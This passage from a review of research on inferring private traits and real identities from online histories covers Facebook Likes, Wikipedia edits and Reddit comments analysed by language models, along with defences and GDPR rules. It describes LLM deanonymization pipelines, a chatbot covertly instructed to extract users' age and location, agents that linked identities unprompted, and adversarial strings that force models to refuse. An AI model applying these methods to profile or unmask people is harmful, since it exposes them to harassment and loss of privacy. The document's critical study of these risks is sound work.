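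Other studies have predicted people's traits from text written by others. Jurgens, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky, cited by Garcia and colleagues, inferred Twitter users' attributes using only text written by their contacts. *Recipient Profiling* (2024) predicts the gender of a message's recipient from the sender's words. People adapt their writing to their reader, and fine-tuning an existing language model was enough to detect the difference. An observer could therefore infer a person's gender from her incoming messages alone.

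The University of Adelaide's *Social media privacy is in the hands of a few friends* quotes Bagrow as saying that joining a platform is "not an individual choice", because people also give away information about their friends. One of the study's smaller results supports this. Friends who often mentioned a person were better sources of information about her, but how often she mentioned them made almost no difference. Mentioning them less would probably not protect her privacy much if they kept mentioning her.

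Leaving Twitter might protect privacy more than the 95% figure suggests. Everyone in the study was still tweeting, and many of their friends' tweets were probably part of conversations with them. Bagrow and colleagues acknowledge that friends may post differently once someone has left, and that what their posts reveal about her can become outdated. The researchers also used each person's own mentions to choose which friends to study. For someone who had never joined, a platform would first have to work out who her friends were. In *Privacy beyond the individual*, a commentary on the study, Garcia (2019) points out that privacy rules give users control over their own personal data, which is of limited use when a platform can make predictions from other people's data.

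## Comment histories read by language models: from traits to identity

A model trained on Likes or edit counts needs users whose traits are already known, because it learns from them which traits a Like or an edit implies. An observer with a language model can often do without such users, because the model has already learned a lot about places, jobs and habits of speech from its training text and can apply that knowledge to a stranger's comments.

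Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Beyond Memorization* with a comment whose writer complains about an intersection on her commute where she always gets stuck "waiting for a hook turn". Drivers make hook turns mainly in Melbourne, and GPT-4 correctly inferred that she lived there. A conventional model could have made the connection only if enough of its labelled users had mentioned hook turns.

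One clue like this can outweigh hundreds of Likes. If one user in 1,000 lives in Melbourne, and people there mention hook turns 10,000 times as often as everyone else, a single mention raises the probability that the writer lives there from 0.1% to about 91%. Such clues are rare, so a longer log matters partly because it is more likely to contain one. If one comment in 500 reveals the writer's city, a history of 11 comments has about a 2% chance of containing at least one such comment, and a history of 857 has about an 82% chance.

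### Eight traits from 520 Reddit profiles

Reddit is a discussion site where people comment under usernames in communities called subreddits. Staab and colleagues sampled 520 public profiles with 5,814 comments, about 11 per profile, from 2012 to early 2016. They used only subreddits where people were likely to mention personal matters.

The researchers read the profiles and labelled whichever of eight traits they could work out: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. They also rated how certain they were and how hard each trait was to infer. The work took about 112 hours. They then gave nine language models the comments without the subreddit names, and compared the models' guesses with the 1,066 labels that the researchers were at least "quite certain" about.

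GPT-4 was the most accurate model. Its first guess matched 85.5% of the labels, and one of its first three guesses was correct for 95.2%. The smallest Llama 2 model matched 51% and the largest 66%. GPT-4 was most accurate on sex (97.8%) and least accurate on income (62.5%), although there were only 40 income labels. Staab and colleagues estimate that the models cost a hundredth as much as human readers and took 1/240 of the time.

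GPT-4 also beat all earlier approaches by a wide margin on the 2018 data from PAN, a yearly contest in inferring traits from text.

GPT-4's score of 85.5% covers only about a quarter of the 4,160 possible answers (eight traits for each of 520 profiles). The researchers left out the rest because they had found no answer or were too unsure of it. The score is therefore not the share of people's traits that GPT-4 could discover, and it doesn't show how often the model would make up an answer when the comments contain no real evidence. About a quarter of all the labels were also at the lowest level of difficulty, which generally means that a comment more or less stated the trait.

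An observer who finds too little in a log can try to get the user to write more. Staab and colleagues simulated a friendly chatbot with a hidden instruction to find out users' age, sex and where they lived. Other models played the users and were instructed not to reveal any of this. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's first guess was right 59% of the time. Real people might be more or less guarded than the simulated users.

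### Eighty-six traits per person

In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) studied much longer histories and did not fix the list of traits in advance. Their system, AutoProfiler, divides the work among several copies of a language model. It reads posts in small batches, records possible traits with the evidence for each, and revises a running profile, much like the models that profiled users of Chinese platforms.

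The researchers collected posts and comments by 250 Reddit users from January to May 2024. Each user had an average of 857 posts and comments of about 42 words each, or some 36,000 words in total. Using GPT-4, AutoProfiler inferred an average of 86 attributes per user, many of which concerned health, relationships or past traumas. Fewer than 5% of users had revealed a direct identifier such as a name or an email address.

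Some clues were indirect. In one example, a user wondered whether he would fit comfortably in a Mazda Miata, a small sports car, and AutoProfiler used this as evidence of his height.

Du and colleagues picked the 250 most active users they could find across several hundred popular subreddits. These users posted nearly six times a day on average. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their system works less well on people who post little.

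### Who decides whether a guess is right

The researchers did not know the true traits of the 250 Reddit users, so two of them checked a random 1,000 of the inferred attributes and counted one as correct if both agreed with it. They agreed with every attribute that AutoProfiler had scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for confidence, which was over 98% of the total.

This perfect score shows that the comments supported the inferences, but the inferences may still be false. If someone pretends to be a doctor to win an argument, the model and the human checkers will probably both infer that she is one. The checkers also saw the model's answer before they judged it, which makes agreement more likely. The labels in Staab and colleagues can be false for the same reason, but the researchers wrote them before running the models, so the models' answers could not have influenced them. The 85.5% they reported therefore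 measures how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful human reader of the same comments.

Du and colleagues ran a second test on Twitter, using outside evidence to check the inferences. They collected tweets by the 100 most-followed individuals, 20 privacy researchers and 100 doctoral students, and masked names, places and organisations in the text. For the most-followed individuals, they gave another copy of GPT-4 each person's real name and used it to check whether each inferred attribute was consistent with its information about that person. It classified as consistent 86% of the attributes that AutoProfiler had inferred with GPT-4 and 89% of those inferred with GPT-5.

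A model's judgment that an attribute is "consistent" with a celebrity is weak evidence, because an attribute such as "cares about family" would fit almost any celebrity. For the academics, the researchers themselves checked the attributes against home pages and professional profiles, and got similar results of 88% to 91%. This is better evidence, but mostly about work and education, since academic home pages rarely mention illness or family trouble. The researchers had also found these people by searching for terms such as "computer science", so some of the answers were probably easy.

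### Synthetic users with known traits

A third test used SynthPAI, a set of comments from 300 invented users. Language models wrote the comments while playing people with assigned traits, so the right answers were known. Each user has about 26 comments, which average 19 words and don't explicitly state the traits.

Du and colleagues compared AutoProfiler with the simpler method of Staab and colleagues, which gives the model all of a person's text at once. These are the accuracies by trait, with GPT-4's earlier results on real profiles for comparison:

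| Trait | Staab and colleagues: GPT-4, real profiles | All text at once: GPT-5, synthetic users | AutoProfiler: GPT-5, synthetic users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sex | 97.8% | 93.2% | 95.7% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% | 89.4% | 94.8% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% | 81.5% | 92.5% |
| Location | 86.2% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Age | 78.3% | 71.9% | 84.8% |
| Occupation | 71.6% | 78.2% | 97.5% |
| Education | 67.8% | 75.2% | 83.5% |
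| Income | 62.5% | 68.4% | 78.9% |

Reading the text in small pieces raised accuracy by about nine points on average, while replacing GPT-4 with GPT-5 in the simpler method raised it by only two or three. Part of AutoProfiler's lead could come from the researchers rerunning it whenever it gave an answer outside the permitted categories, until the answer fitted.

High scores on synthetic users may not carry over to real ones. A language model asked to write as a nurse in Glasgow will probably include familiar signs of the job and the city, which another language model will recognise. Real nurses spend much of their time online talking about other things.

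Du and colleagues also tested whether irrelevant comments, as opposed to deliberately deceptive ones, would mislead the system. They randomly replaced 10% of each synthetic user's comments with comments by other users and kept the true traits the same. With GPT-4, accuracy fell only slightly. This would be expected if evidence adds up across comments, since 10% of 26 comments is two or three, and comments from random strangers are unlikely to point to the same false trait.

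### Traits that users declared themselves

*Hidden Signals in Language* (Agarwalla and Sayer, 2026) took its labels from PANDORA, a data set of Reddit users who had declared traits such as gender, country, age or personality type in tags beside their usernames. The labels could still be false, but they did not depend on anyone's reading of the comments being tested.

The method was closer to those of the older studies. It turned each comment into a list of numbers that represent its meaning, and trained logistic regression and decision trees on labelled examples. The final experiments covered more than a million comments. Each prediction used a single comment, whereas Staab and colleagues gave language models everything they had on a person.

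Agarwalla and Sayer report the "lift" in macro-F1 (the average of the F-measures for the two groups), meaning the improvement over always guessing the larger group. The lift averaged 0.254 for being female, 0.248 for being American and 0.242 for being under 25. It was between 0.20 and 0.23 for the four personality traits, and averaged 0.232 across all the traits.

These figures are less impressive than they seem. If two groups are equally large, always guessing the same group gives an F-measure of 0.67 for that group and 0 for the other, so the macro-F1 is 0.33. Tossing a coin gives 0.50, already a lift of 0.17. The lift for gender would correspond to a macro-F1 of about 0.59, or roughly 59% correct. Some of the data were not evenly split, so the true figures will differ somewhat.

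Even 59% may be too high. The researchers first searched for promising combinations of trait and subreddit and reported results only for those. They also do not mention making sure that no person's comments appeared in both the training set and the test set. If the same people appeared in both, the classifier could have learned to recognise individuals by their favourite subjects.

The results are consistent with the much higher accuracies for whole profiles. If each comment pointed to the right gender 59% of the time and the comments were independent, a majority vote over 100 comments would be right about 96% of the time. One person's comments repeat much of the same information, so the real figure would be lower.

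Subreddits about basic income and personal finance were among the best sources of evidence on traits in general, while one about a personality type was a fairly poor source of evidence on personality. Agarwalla and Sayer point out that people who discuss money often describe their own circumstances, for example by mentioning that they are single men. Much of the signal may therefore have come from people stating their traits outright.

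### From traits to a name

Re-identification means linking an account without a real name to a named person, or to another account of the same person. Traits make this possible because each one rules out many of the remaining candidates. In a city of a million people, about 500,000 are women. If 6% of them are in their early forties, 30,000 are left. If 1% of those speak Portuguese, 300 are left, and if one in 300 of those is a pharmacist, one is left. None of these facts is unusual, and she might mention them years apart.

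*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) recounts Latanya Sweeney's finding that zip code, birth date and gender were enough to single out 87% of the US population. But errors accumulate as inferred traits are combined. If five inferred traits are each 90% likely to be right, all five will be right only 59% of the time. The rest of the time, a search that requires all five to match will exclude the person the observer is looking for.

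Du and colleagues tried such searches by hand on LinkedIn, which has over a billion professional profiles. They picked the ten Reddit users who had revealed the most identifying traits. Searching with AutoProfiler's results left five or fewer candidate profiles for each user. Traits from a commercial tool for detecting personal information left 340 to 620, and traits from the simpler method of Staab and colleagues left 37 to 89.

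One user's location, occupation, education and gender matched only one LinkedIn profile, and the person's age and language also fit. This is strong evidence that the profile belongs to the user, but not proof, because the user may not have a LinkedIn profile and the match may be someone similar.

The researchers then tested how the amount of activity affects the search. They divided the Reddit users into seven groups by number of comments, drew five people at random from each, and counted how many LinkedIn profiles still fitted:

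| Comments | Attributes inferred per user | LinkedIn profiles left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 300 | 28 | 88 |
| 300–400 | 44 | 73 |
| 400–500 | 48 | 61 |
| 500–600 | 51 | 42 |
| 600–700 | 60 | 32 |
| 700–800 | 85 | 21 |
| Over 800 | 99 | 10 |

The number of candidates fell at every step, but most of the narrowing happened before the first row. Going from a billion profiles to 88 takes about 23 bits of information, and going from 88 to 10 takes about three more. Those three bits still matter in practice because an observer can check ten people in an afternoon.

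With only five people in each group, one unusual occupation could shift a result considerably. The groups also contain different people, so the table doesn't show what happens as one person's log grows. People who comment more may simply be more open about themselves.

For the synthetic users, Du and colleagues could check the matches. They compared the traits inferred for each user with the true profiles of all 300, and ranked the profiles by how few traits disagreed:

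| Comments | Right profile ranked first | Right profile in the top two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 15 | 66% | 83% |
| 15–20 | 69% | 92% |
| 20–25 | 73% | 95% |
| Over 25 | 88% | 94% |

A random guess would be right one time in 300. Identifying these users took far fewer comments than identifying the Reddit users, mainly because there were only 300 candidates and the correct one was always among them. Profiles with identical traits shared a rank, so some of the first places may have been ties.

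People may partly protect themselves without technical help. Du and colleagues found that Reddit users who revealed more sensitive details tended to reveal fewer identifying ones.

### Linking two histories of the same person

Searching by hand doesn't scale to thousands of people. Lermen and colleagues automated the whole process. Their system uses language models to summarise each history, find similar ones in a large pool, choose the most likely match, and estimate the confidence in that match. If the confidence is too low, the system makes no guess. Recall here is the share of people it matches correctly.

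In one experiment, researchers split the 2024 activity of 9,781 Reddit users into two halves, one from r/movies, a large general forum, and the other from five smaller film communities. The system had to pair up the halves using only the films discussed in each, with estimated ratings and dates. Every user had mentioned at least one film in both halves.

| Films in common | Users | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
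| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |

Opinions about ten films were enough to link almost half of the people in the last group. But few people were in that group, and recall for the whole sample was only 8.5%. The recalls in the four groups average to exactly 8.5%, which suggests that the researchers used one confidence threshold for everybody. If so, the 90% precision applies to the sample as a whole, and guesses about people with one film in common may have been less reliable.

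Another experiment used comments on all topics from Reddit users who had been active for at least three years. The researchers split each user's history into an earlier and a later part, each with at least 100 comments. They discarded a full year of comments in between so that the parts would not share the same news or passing circumstances. The system had to find the later half of 5,000 users among 10,000 candidates, half of whom were other users added to make the task harder.

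The system matched 67.3% of the users at 90% precision and 38.4% at 99% precision. A conventional method that compared the subreddits people had posted in matched only 0.4% and 0.2%. The system compared summaries that consisted mostly of lasting traits, such as a region, profession, hobby or political view. It therefore identified people by their inferred traits, even though no single trait was unique.

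An observer targeting only one person would do less well. The system's last step ranked all the proposed matches against each other, which works only with a large batch of targets. Without this step, recall at 90% precision was 47.8%.

Lermen and colleagues also started from real names. They took 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, a technology forum, removed the links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts, and then tried to match each profile to its account. With 1,000 accounts to search, the system found the right account for 68% of the profiles at 90% precision. With 89,000 accounts, it found 55%, so making the pool 89 times larger lowered the share by only 13 points. Extrapolating from these results, the researchers estimate that the system would find about 45% in a pool of a million accounts.

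### Easier targets than most

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these people were probably easier to identify than typical users. Someone who links her forum account to LinkedIn is not trying to hide and has likely written more freely about her work. Two halves of one account are also more alike than a person's main account and one she created to keep a secret.

In their tests with web-searching agents, the success rate varied widely between groups of people. Among 338 Hacker News users who had linked to LinkedIn, the agent correctly named 67% after the researchers removed direct identifiers, and 90% of its guesses were right. Among 36 Reddit users who had asked for advice on their CVs, it named only 25%. Many of the Reddit users' comments were about software in general and mentioned no employer or project. Each search cost between one and four dollars.

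The researchers argue that their measured recall may overstate recall for ordinary users, but that the rate of wrong guesses should stay about the same. Even so, precision would fall. In the test with a year's gap, the system made about 67 correct and 7 or 8 wrong matches per 100 people. If it correctly matched only 20 in 100 more careful users and made as many wrong matches, its precision would be about 73%.

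Precision also depends on how many of the people have a second account to find. Lermen and colleagues give this formula:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

Here π is the share of people who have a match in the pool, and TPR is recall. FMR is the share of people with a match whom the system links to the wrong account, and FPIR is the share of people without a match whom it links to an account.

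They report that the system without the final ranking step keeps a recall of about 9% at 90% precision even if only one person in 10,000 has a match. The test was too small to establish this. According to the formula, the system could falsely match at most about one in a million people who have no match, and the test included only 5,000 such people. Even if the system falsely matched none of them, the true rate could still be six in 10,000. At that rate, fewer than 2% of its guesses would be right.

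### Less text and newer models

Newer systems can work with much less material. In 2006, Netflix published film ratings without names for a competition, and researchers later linked some of them to public profiles on the film site IMDb. Ko, Jeong and colleagues repeated this kind of attack with language-model agents in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026). In the version with the fewest clues, the agents identified 79.2% of people, while a conventional matching method identified 56.0%. In a separate benchmark, agents sometimes linked people's identities during other tasks without being asked.

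In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested 15 model configurations on 822 synthetic interviews about using AI at work. Each interview was based on public information about a real person and contained about 800 words of answers. The best systems, which could search the web, identified 47% to 48% of the people. Guesses that the six strongest systems marked as highly confident were right 89% to 97% of the time, so an observer could discard most of the wrong guesses. Three models without web access still identified 15% to 28% of the people from what they had learned in training.

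All 822 people had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit and linked to a web page about themselves, and the interviews drew on such pages. In 1,250 real interviews with names removed, Wen and Li could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. The true number may be higher because only the company that ran the interviews knows who took part, but 3.4% is far below 48%.

The newest measurement comes from *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Iyyer, 2026), which reports that Claude Fable 5.2 could name the username behind 69% of individual comments by Redditors with more than 500 posts in the past year. The model had no web access, list of candidates or other samples of the person's writing.

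The model could also identify who wrote 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from ICML, a machine-learning conference. The conference had never published these reviews, so the model can't have memorised them and must have recognised the reviewers from their other writing or their interests. *审稿人匿名的时代结束了！Claude一句话就能找出谁是谁* (一水, 2026), a Chinese news report on the research, gives lower figures for four other models: about 49% for Claude Opus 5.5, 38% for Gemini 4 Argon, 22% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 5% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

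There were 3,342 reviewers, so even the lowest score is far above chance. Reviewers at such a conference have usually published papers under their own names, so a model has more of their writing to learn from than it would for most people.

Iyyer found that accuracy depends on how much of a person's writing was in the model's training data. The model's answer when asked how familiar it was with someone predicted whether it could recognise their work. A long public log can therefore expose its author in a way that the earlier studies did not measure. Besides containing more clues, it may train the model to recognise her writing. The model could then link a comment she posts from a new, empty account to her old username, and anyone who has that username can read the rest of the log.

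## Hiding, rewriting and deleting traces

Someone who wants her log to reveal less can hide traces from a model, reword them or delete them. How much this helps depends on who is trying to infer her traits. A platform can agree to ignore a trace it still holds, but a stranger who has copied a public log has made no such agreement.

### Hiding Likes from the model

In *Enhancing Transparency and Control when Drawing Data-Driven Inferences about Individuals*, Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues (2016) asked how many Likes a Facebook user would have to hide to block one prediction. Their method, cloaking, leaves a Like on the account but makes the model treat it as absent. They rebuilt Kosinski and colleagues' 2013 model with data from 164,883 Americans who had used the same app.

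For each trait, the researchers assumed that an advertiser would target the 10% of users with the highest scores. They then removed each targeted user's Likes one at a time, starting with the one with the largest weight, until the user dropped out of the top 10%. Across 23 traits, this took an average of 7.5 removals. For most traits, the targeted users had an average of 200 to 300 Likes. It took about three removals to avoid being targeted as "lesbian" and about 14 for "single".

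Wrong predictions were easier to block than correct ones. Someone the model had correctly flagged as Muslim needed to hide about 28 Likes, while someone it had wrongly flagged needed to hide only three. If everyone hid five Likes, Muslims would probably make up a larger share of the people still flagged.

Blocking a prediction also leaves the user only just below the cutoff. She still scores higher than almost 90% of users, so an advertiser who targeted the top 20% instead would reach her again.

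Chen and colleagues kept the model fixed while users hid their Likes, so they did not measure the effect of retraining. A retrained model would probably put more weight on related Likes that people had left visible. They also tried a different type of model, naive Bayes, which raised the average number of Likes users had to hide from 7.5 to 51. Naive Bayes counts overlapping evidence in full, so a score based on dozens of similar Likes stays high after a user hides a few of them. Users had to hide an average of 321 Likes to block the prediction "female". Most people had fewer Likes than that, so the women it flagged must have had very long lists. A company could make hiding much harder by using naive Bayes, which was only slightly less accurate.

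### New Likes undo the protection

In *The Impact of Cloaking Digital Footprints on User Privacy and Personalization* (2023), Goethals, Matz and colleagues tested how long hiding Likes protects users. They removed a random half of each person's Likes, hid enough of the rest to take flagged users out of the top 5%, and gradually put the missing half back to simulate new activity.

One user in the data had 88 Likes and a score of 0.161 for being a Republican, just above the cutoff of 0.148. Hiding "Conservative" and "Chick-fil-A" lowered his score to 0.140. Once his list of Likes had doubled, his score was 0.225 even with those two still hidden, and the cutoff had risen only to 0.194.

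His case was typical. Among users flagged as men, 57.6% were still protected after their lists of Likes had grown by 10%, and 21.5% after the lists had doubled. More than 80% of the users flagged as Republicans were eventually flagged again.

Hiding whole groups of Likes worked better. The researchers sorted pages into 50 groups that tended to attract the same people, such as one for right-wing politics and another for Christianity. If a user had to hide one page, the system also hid the rest of its group, including any pages he Liked later. This kept 86.6% of the flagged men protected after their lists of Likes had doubled. The Republican in the example had 26 of his 175 Likes hidden instead of two. Predictions of personality from the remaining Likes also became slightly less accurate for users in general, which is a drawback for anyone who wants personalized recommendations.

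The data had no dates, so these figures assume that people's tastes stay the same. Someone whose interests change may stay hidden for longer.

Hiding Likes from an advertising model takes almost nothing away from other users, so it does little harm to an open record. But only the company knows which Likes to hide, and only it can make its model ignore them.

### Rewriting comments

A user can rewrite a comment before posting it without the platform's help. Ordinary anonymisation tools look for names, places and numbers, and miss indirect clues. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, give the example of someone who walked over to see the "left shark" after her final exams. She names no location, but the phrase refers to a dancer in the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show, which places her in Glendale, Arizona.

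One method uses a language model to guess the writer's traits and explain its reasoning, and a second model to remove or generalise the clues that the first one used. This repeats for up to five rounds. The researchers tested the method on 426 Reddit profiles, with GPT-4 making the final guesses. Separately, 50 people rated rewritten synthetic texts for readability and preserved meaning, with scores given here on a scale from 0 to 1.

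| Version of the text | Traits guessed correctly | Readability | Meaning kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 86.7% | – | – |
| Masked by Microsoft's Azure tool | 66.3% | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Rewritten, three rounds | 45.3% | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Rewritten, five rounds | 41.6% | Not rated | Not rated |

Rewriting therefore protected people better than masking and left the text more readable, but each round removed more of the meaning. After one round, the rating for meaning was 0.79.

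The model made some of the remaining correct guesses without any specific clue. In one case, the rewriting had removed every mention of the writer's sex from a comment about lipstick, but the model still guessed correctly that she was a woman. Preventing that guess would have required changing the subject of the comment.

Rewriting was much better at hiding precise locations. After three rounds of rewriting, GPT-4 identified the right city in 1.3% of cases, compared with 24.6% after masking, although it still identified the right country in 46%. Knowing someone's city narrows a search for their name far more than knowing their country, so rewriting may protect people from re-identification better than the overall figures suggest.

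The tests covered only short histories of at most about 700 words per profile, while the active Reddit users studied by Du and colleagues had written about 36,000. Faint evidence that survives in each comment can add up. Suppose a clue appears in the comments of 55% of group A and 45% of group B, and rewriting changes these figures to 52% and 48%. An observer would then need about six times as many independent clues to reach the same accuracy, but a long log may well contain that many.

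Staab and colleagues put the cost of rewriting at under 3.5 cents per comment per round. Three rounds on a history of 857 comments would cost up to $90. That is affordable, but the author would also have to accept hundreds of small changes to the meaning of her comments.

### Making the model refuse

In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve on this method in two ways. The first, TRACE, gives the rewriting model the words that mattered most to a guess and the steps that led from those words to the guess. The table shows how often GPT-4o guessed correctly.

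| Texts | Rewriting model | No defence | Method of Staab and colleagues | TRACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic comments | GPT-3.5 | 71% | 39% | 28% |
| Synthetic comments | GPT-4o | 71% | 26% | 27% |
| Synthetic profiles | GPT-3.5 | 71% | 46% | 41% |
| Synthetic profiles | GPT-4o | 71% | 42% | 34% |
| Real Reddit comments | GPT-4o | 79% | 41% | 30% |

TRACE usually protected people better than the older method, but on the synthetic comments this advantage disappeared when GPT-4o did the rewriting instead of the weaker GPT-3.5. Another model scored the quality of the rewritten text out of 100. With GPT-3.5, TRACE scored 81 and the older method 92; with GPT-4o, they scored 87 and 88. On those comments, TRACE seems to have protected people better only where it also did more damage to the text.

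The Reddit test was probably very small. Every percentage the paper reports for it is a multiple of one seventieth, which suggests there were only 70 traits to guess. The difference between 41% and 30% would then be eight answers.

The second method, RPS, leaves the comment unchanged and adds a string that makes a language model refuse to guess. A program replaces parts of the string at random and keeps the changes that make a reply starting with "I cannot" or "I apologize" more likely. On four open models, RPS alone reduced accuracy from 41–57% to below 7%, and adding TRACE reduced it to below 5%. If an attacker guessed at random whenever the model refused, the success rate with RPS alone would still be below 18%.

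However, the comment still contains all the evidence. When Yan and colleagues cut a few characters off the end of the text, accuracy with one Llama model rose from 1.7% to 27.4%. When GPT-4o cleaned up the text first, accuracy with another rose from zero to 33.9%. The search for a string also needs access to a model's internal probabilities, so they could not run it on GPT or Gemini. No string can make a logistic regression refuse, and a comment that stays online for ten years will be exposed to models that nobody has tested the string on.

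For models that rarely refuse, the researchers looked for strings that make them answer wrongly instead. This could backfire for a trait with two values, because an observer who recognises the trick can reverse the answer.

### Deleting posts and hiding profiles

Rewriting works best before publication. People can delete older posts, but deleting them at random achieves little when the log is long. In the earlier example of weak, independent traces, deleting half of 100 traces lowers the AUC from 0.92 to 0.84, but deleting half of 300 lowers it only from 0.99 to 0.96. Consistent with this, Du and colleagues found that swapping a tenth of a user's comments for other people's hardly affected GPT-4.

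Deleting the most revealing posts would help more, if the user can find them. Someone who complains about waiting for a hook turn may not realise that this suggests she lives in Melbourne.

Copies are a more serious problem, because deleting a comment from Reddit does not remove it from a collection that someone has downloaded. The Reddit comments that Staab and colleagues used were already in several large public collections. Even where the law gives a person a right to erasure, she has to know who holds a copy. A language model trained on her comments may also still recognise her style. Someone who stops contributing leaves the whole log in place, and predictions for some groups of retired Wikipedia editors kept improving after they left.

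In June 2025 Reddit introduced a milder option that lets users hide some or all of their posts and comments from their profile page. The posts remain visible in the subreddits where they appeared, so search engines and data collectors can still find them. Moderators can see the full history of someone who has recently taken part in their community.

The setting stops a colleague or an angry stranger from reading years of comments in one sitting, which is probably the threat most users worry about. It protects much less against an observer who downloads whole subreddits and sorts the comments by username. It also makes it harder for other users to check whether an account posts the same advertisement everywhere or argues in bad faith, though the exception for moderators keeps some of this checking possible.

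### Wikipedia's public record

Wikipedia has stronger reasons to keep its record open. The edit history credits people for their work and lets other editors check who added a false claim or whether someone keeps promoting the same company. Rewriting the text of edits would do little to hide private traits, because Rizoiu and colleagues predicted them without using that text.

Lieberman and Lin (2009), in *You Are Where You Edit*, showed that edit histories can also reveal where people live. For each registered editor, they took the edited articles with map coordinates, removed the most distant 5%, and drew the smallest outline around the remaining places. For 31% of the 67,638 editors, the outline covered less than one square degree, roughly 100 km by 100 km.

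To find out why, they read the user pages of 100 editors who had small outlines and had edited at least ten such articles. Of these, 56 said they lived in the area and 19 said they were born there. The other editors may have had local ties they didn't mention. Only 29% of the editors who had worked on articles with coordinates had a user page, so for most of them the edits could reveal something they had not chosen to publish.

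This method worked less well on longer logs. Among editors who had worked on fewer than five such articles, 47% had a small outline. The paper's totals imply that only about 10% of the other editors did. An outline tends to grow as someone edits more widely, even if most of her edits are still about her home town. A method that looked for the densest cluster of edits would probably do better with a long history.

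Some editors take precautions against this. For *Privacy, Anonymity, and Perceived Risk in Open Collaboration* (2017), Forte, Andalibi and Greenstadt interviewed 11 Wikipedia editors who had thought about their privacy and 12 users of Tor, a network that conceals where an internet connection comes from. One editor avoided articles about his school and neighbourhood while logged in, because it was "weirdly easy to piece together someone's identity".

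Eight of the 11 Wikipedia editors described harassment or intimidation, and five feared for their own safety or that of people close to them. The threats against people in central roles came mostly from other editors, often after a dispute. Many of these people had not worried about privacy when they joined, and their early edits were already public by the time they became administrators. Forte and colleagues suggest letting editors start a new account, with no public link to the old one, when they take on such a role. That would protect them, but other editors could no longer judge them by their record.

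Editors who protect themselves can also make the encyclopedia worse. One editor, who had expertise in reproductive health and used her real name, stopped working on the abortion article even though she had an obstetrics textbook open beside her. She feared the edits would count against her when she applied to medical school. The interviews can't show how common this is, because the researchers looked for people with privacy concerns.

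Tor would not have solved her problem. It hides a user's IP address, which identifies an internet connection and often gives a rough location. But Wikipedia doesn't publish the IP addresses of people who edit from an account, as the Signpost, a newspaper written by Wikipedia editors, pointed out in its review of the study. The list of their edits exposes them instead.

When Rizoiu and colleagues presented their predictions to the Wikimedia community in 2016, the head of its research team asked what the site should do about them. Rizoiu proposed letting editors ask to have their usernames replaced with random noise in the public copies of Wikipedia's database. This would make bulk analysis harder, but Wikipedia's history pages would still show the names, and older copies of the database would still be in circulation.

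The protection would also depend on how the random codes were assigned. If an editor had the same code everywhere, an observer could still read her whole log and infer her traits. Giving each edit its own code would remove the link between her edits, but researchers and other editors use that link to trace long campaigns of vandalism.

Wikipedia has since made a narrower change for people who edit without an account. The site used to publish their IP addresses, but in 2025 English Wikipedia began giving them temporary accounts with automatically generated names. Administrators and some other trusted editors could still see the addresses, so hiding them from the public hardly hinders the fight against vandalism. Edits under one temporary name still form a log, but a short one, because the name lasts only as long as a cookie in the person's browser.

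Temporary accounts don't protect registered editors, who faced a more direct threat in 2025. In January the *Forward*, a Jewish American newspaper, reported that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, planned to "identify and target" editors whom it accused of antisemitism. In August two Republican members of the US House of Representatives asked the Wikimedia Foundation for records that could help identify certain editors, as part of an inquiry into alleged manipulation of articles. Editors can do little to protect themselves from such efforts by changing their habits now, because their past edits are already public.

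### Which inferences people accept

All these defences assume that people want to prevent inferences, but some may not mind them. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could infer from their own conversations. The participants rated 215 inferences. They had picked about half themselves, and the system added others that it flagged as especially sensitive.

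Most participants were more curious than upset. They considered 77% of the inferences accurate, and their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5. Still, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest, averaging 1.7, for the 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising. One participant had not expected her conversations to suggest that she might be socially isolated.

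Comfort depended heavily on who would use the inference:

| Who uses the inference | Average comfort out of 5 |
| --- | --- |
| The AI company, to improve conversations | 3.75 |
| Advertisers | 2.58 |
| Other companies' tools that act for the user | 2.34 |

Participants mainly wanted to be able to correct wrong inferences and to limit who could use accurate ones. One objected that the system had inferred a lasting habit from a single request.

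The eighteen participants already used ChatGPT regularly, so they were probably more relaxed about such systems than the general public. They were also judging private conversations with a company they had chosen to deal with. Neither control is easy to provide for a public log, because an editor can't correct a profile she doesn't know exists, and she can't let other editors check her work while keeping advertisers from reading the same pages.

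## European rulings on inferred traits and unlimited data use

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts what companies may do with people's data, including comments and edits that remain open to every reader. Two rulings by the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, largely determine how the GDPR treats inferred traits and how much of a long log a company may use.

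### The rules in plain words

Personal data means any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. A username can be enough to identify someone. Anyone who uses such data needs a legal basis. Companies often rely on "legitimate interest", which requires them to weigh their own interests against the person's.

| Rule | Where it is | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
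| Special categories | Article 9(1) | Nobody may process data revealing ethnic origin, political opinions, religion or union membership, or data about health, sex life or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Genetic data and some biometric data have the same protection. |
| Manifestly made public | Article 9(2)(e) | This exception covers sensitive data that the person has clearly and deliberately published. |
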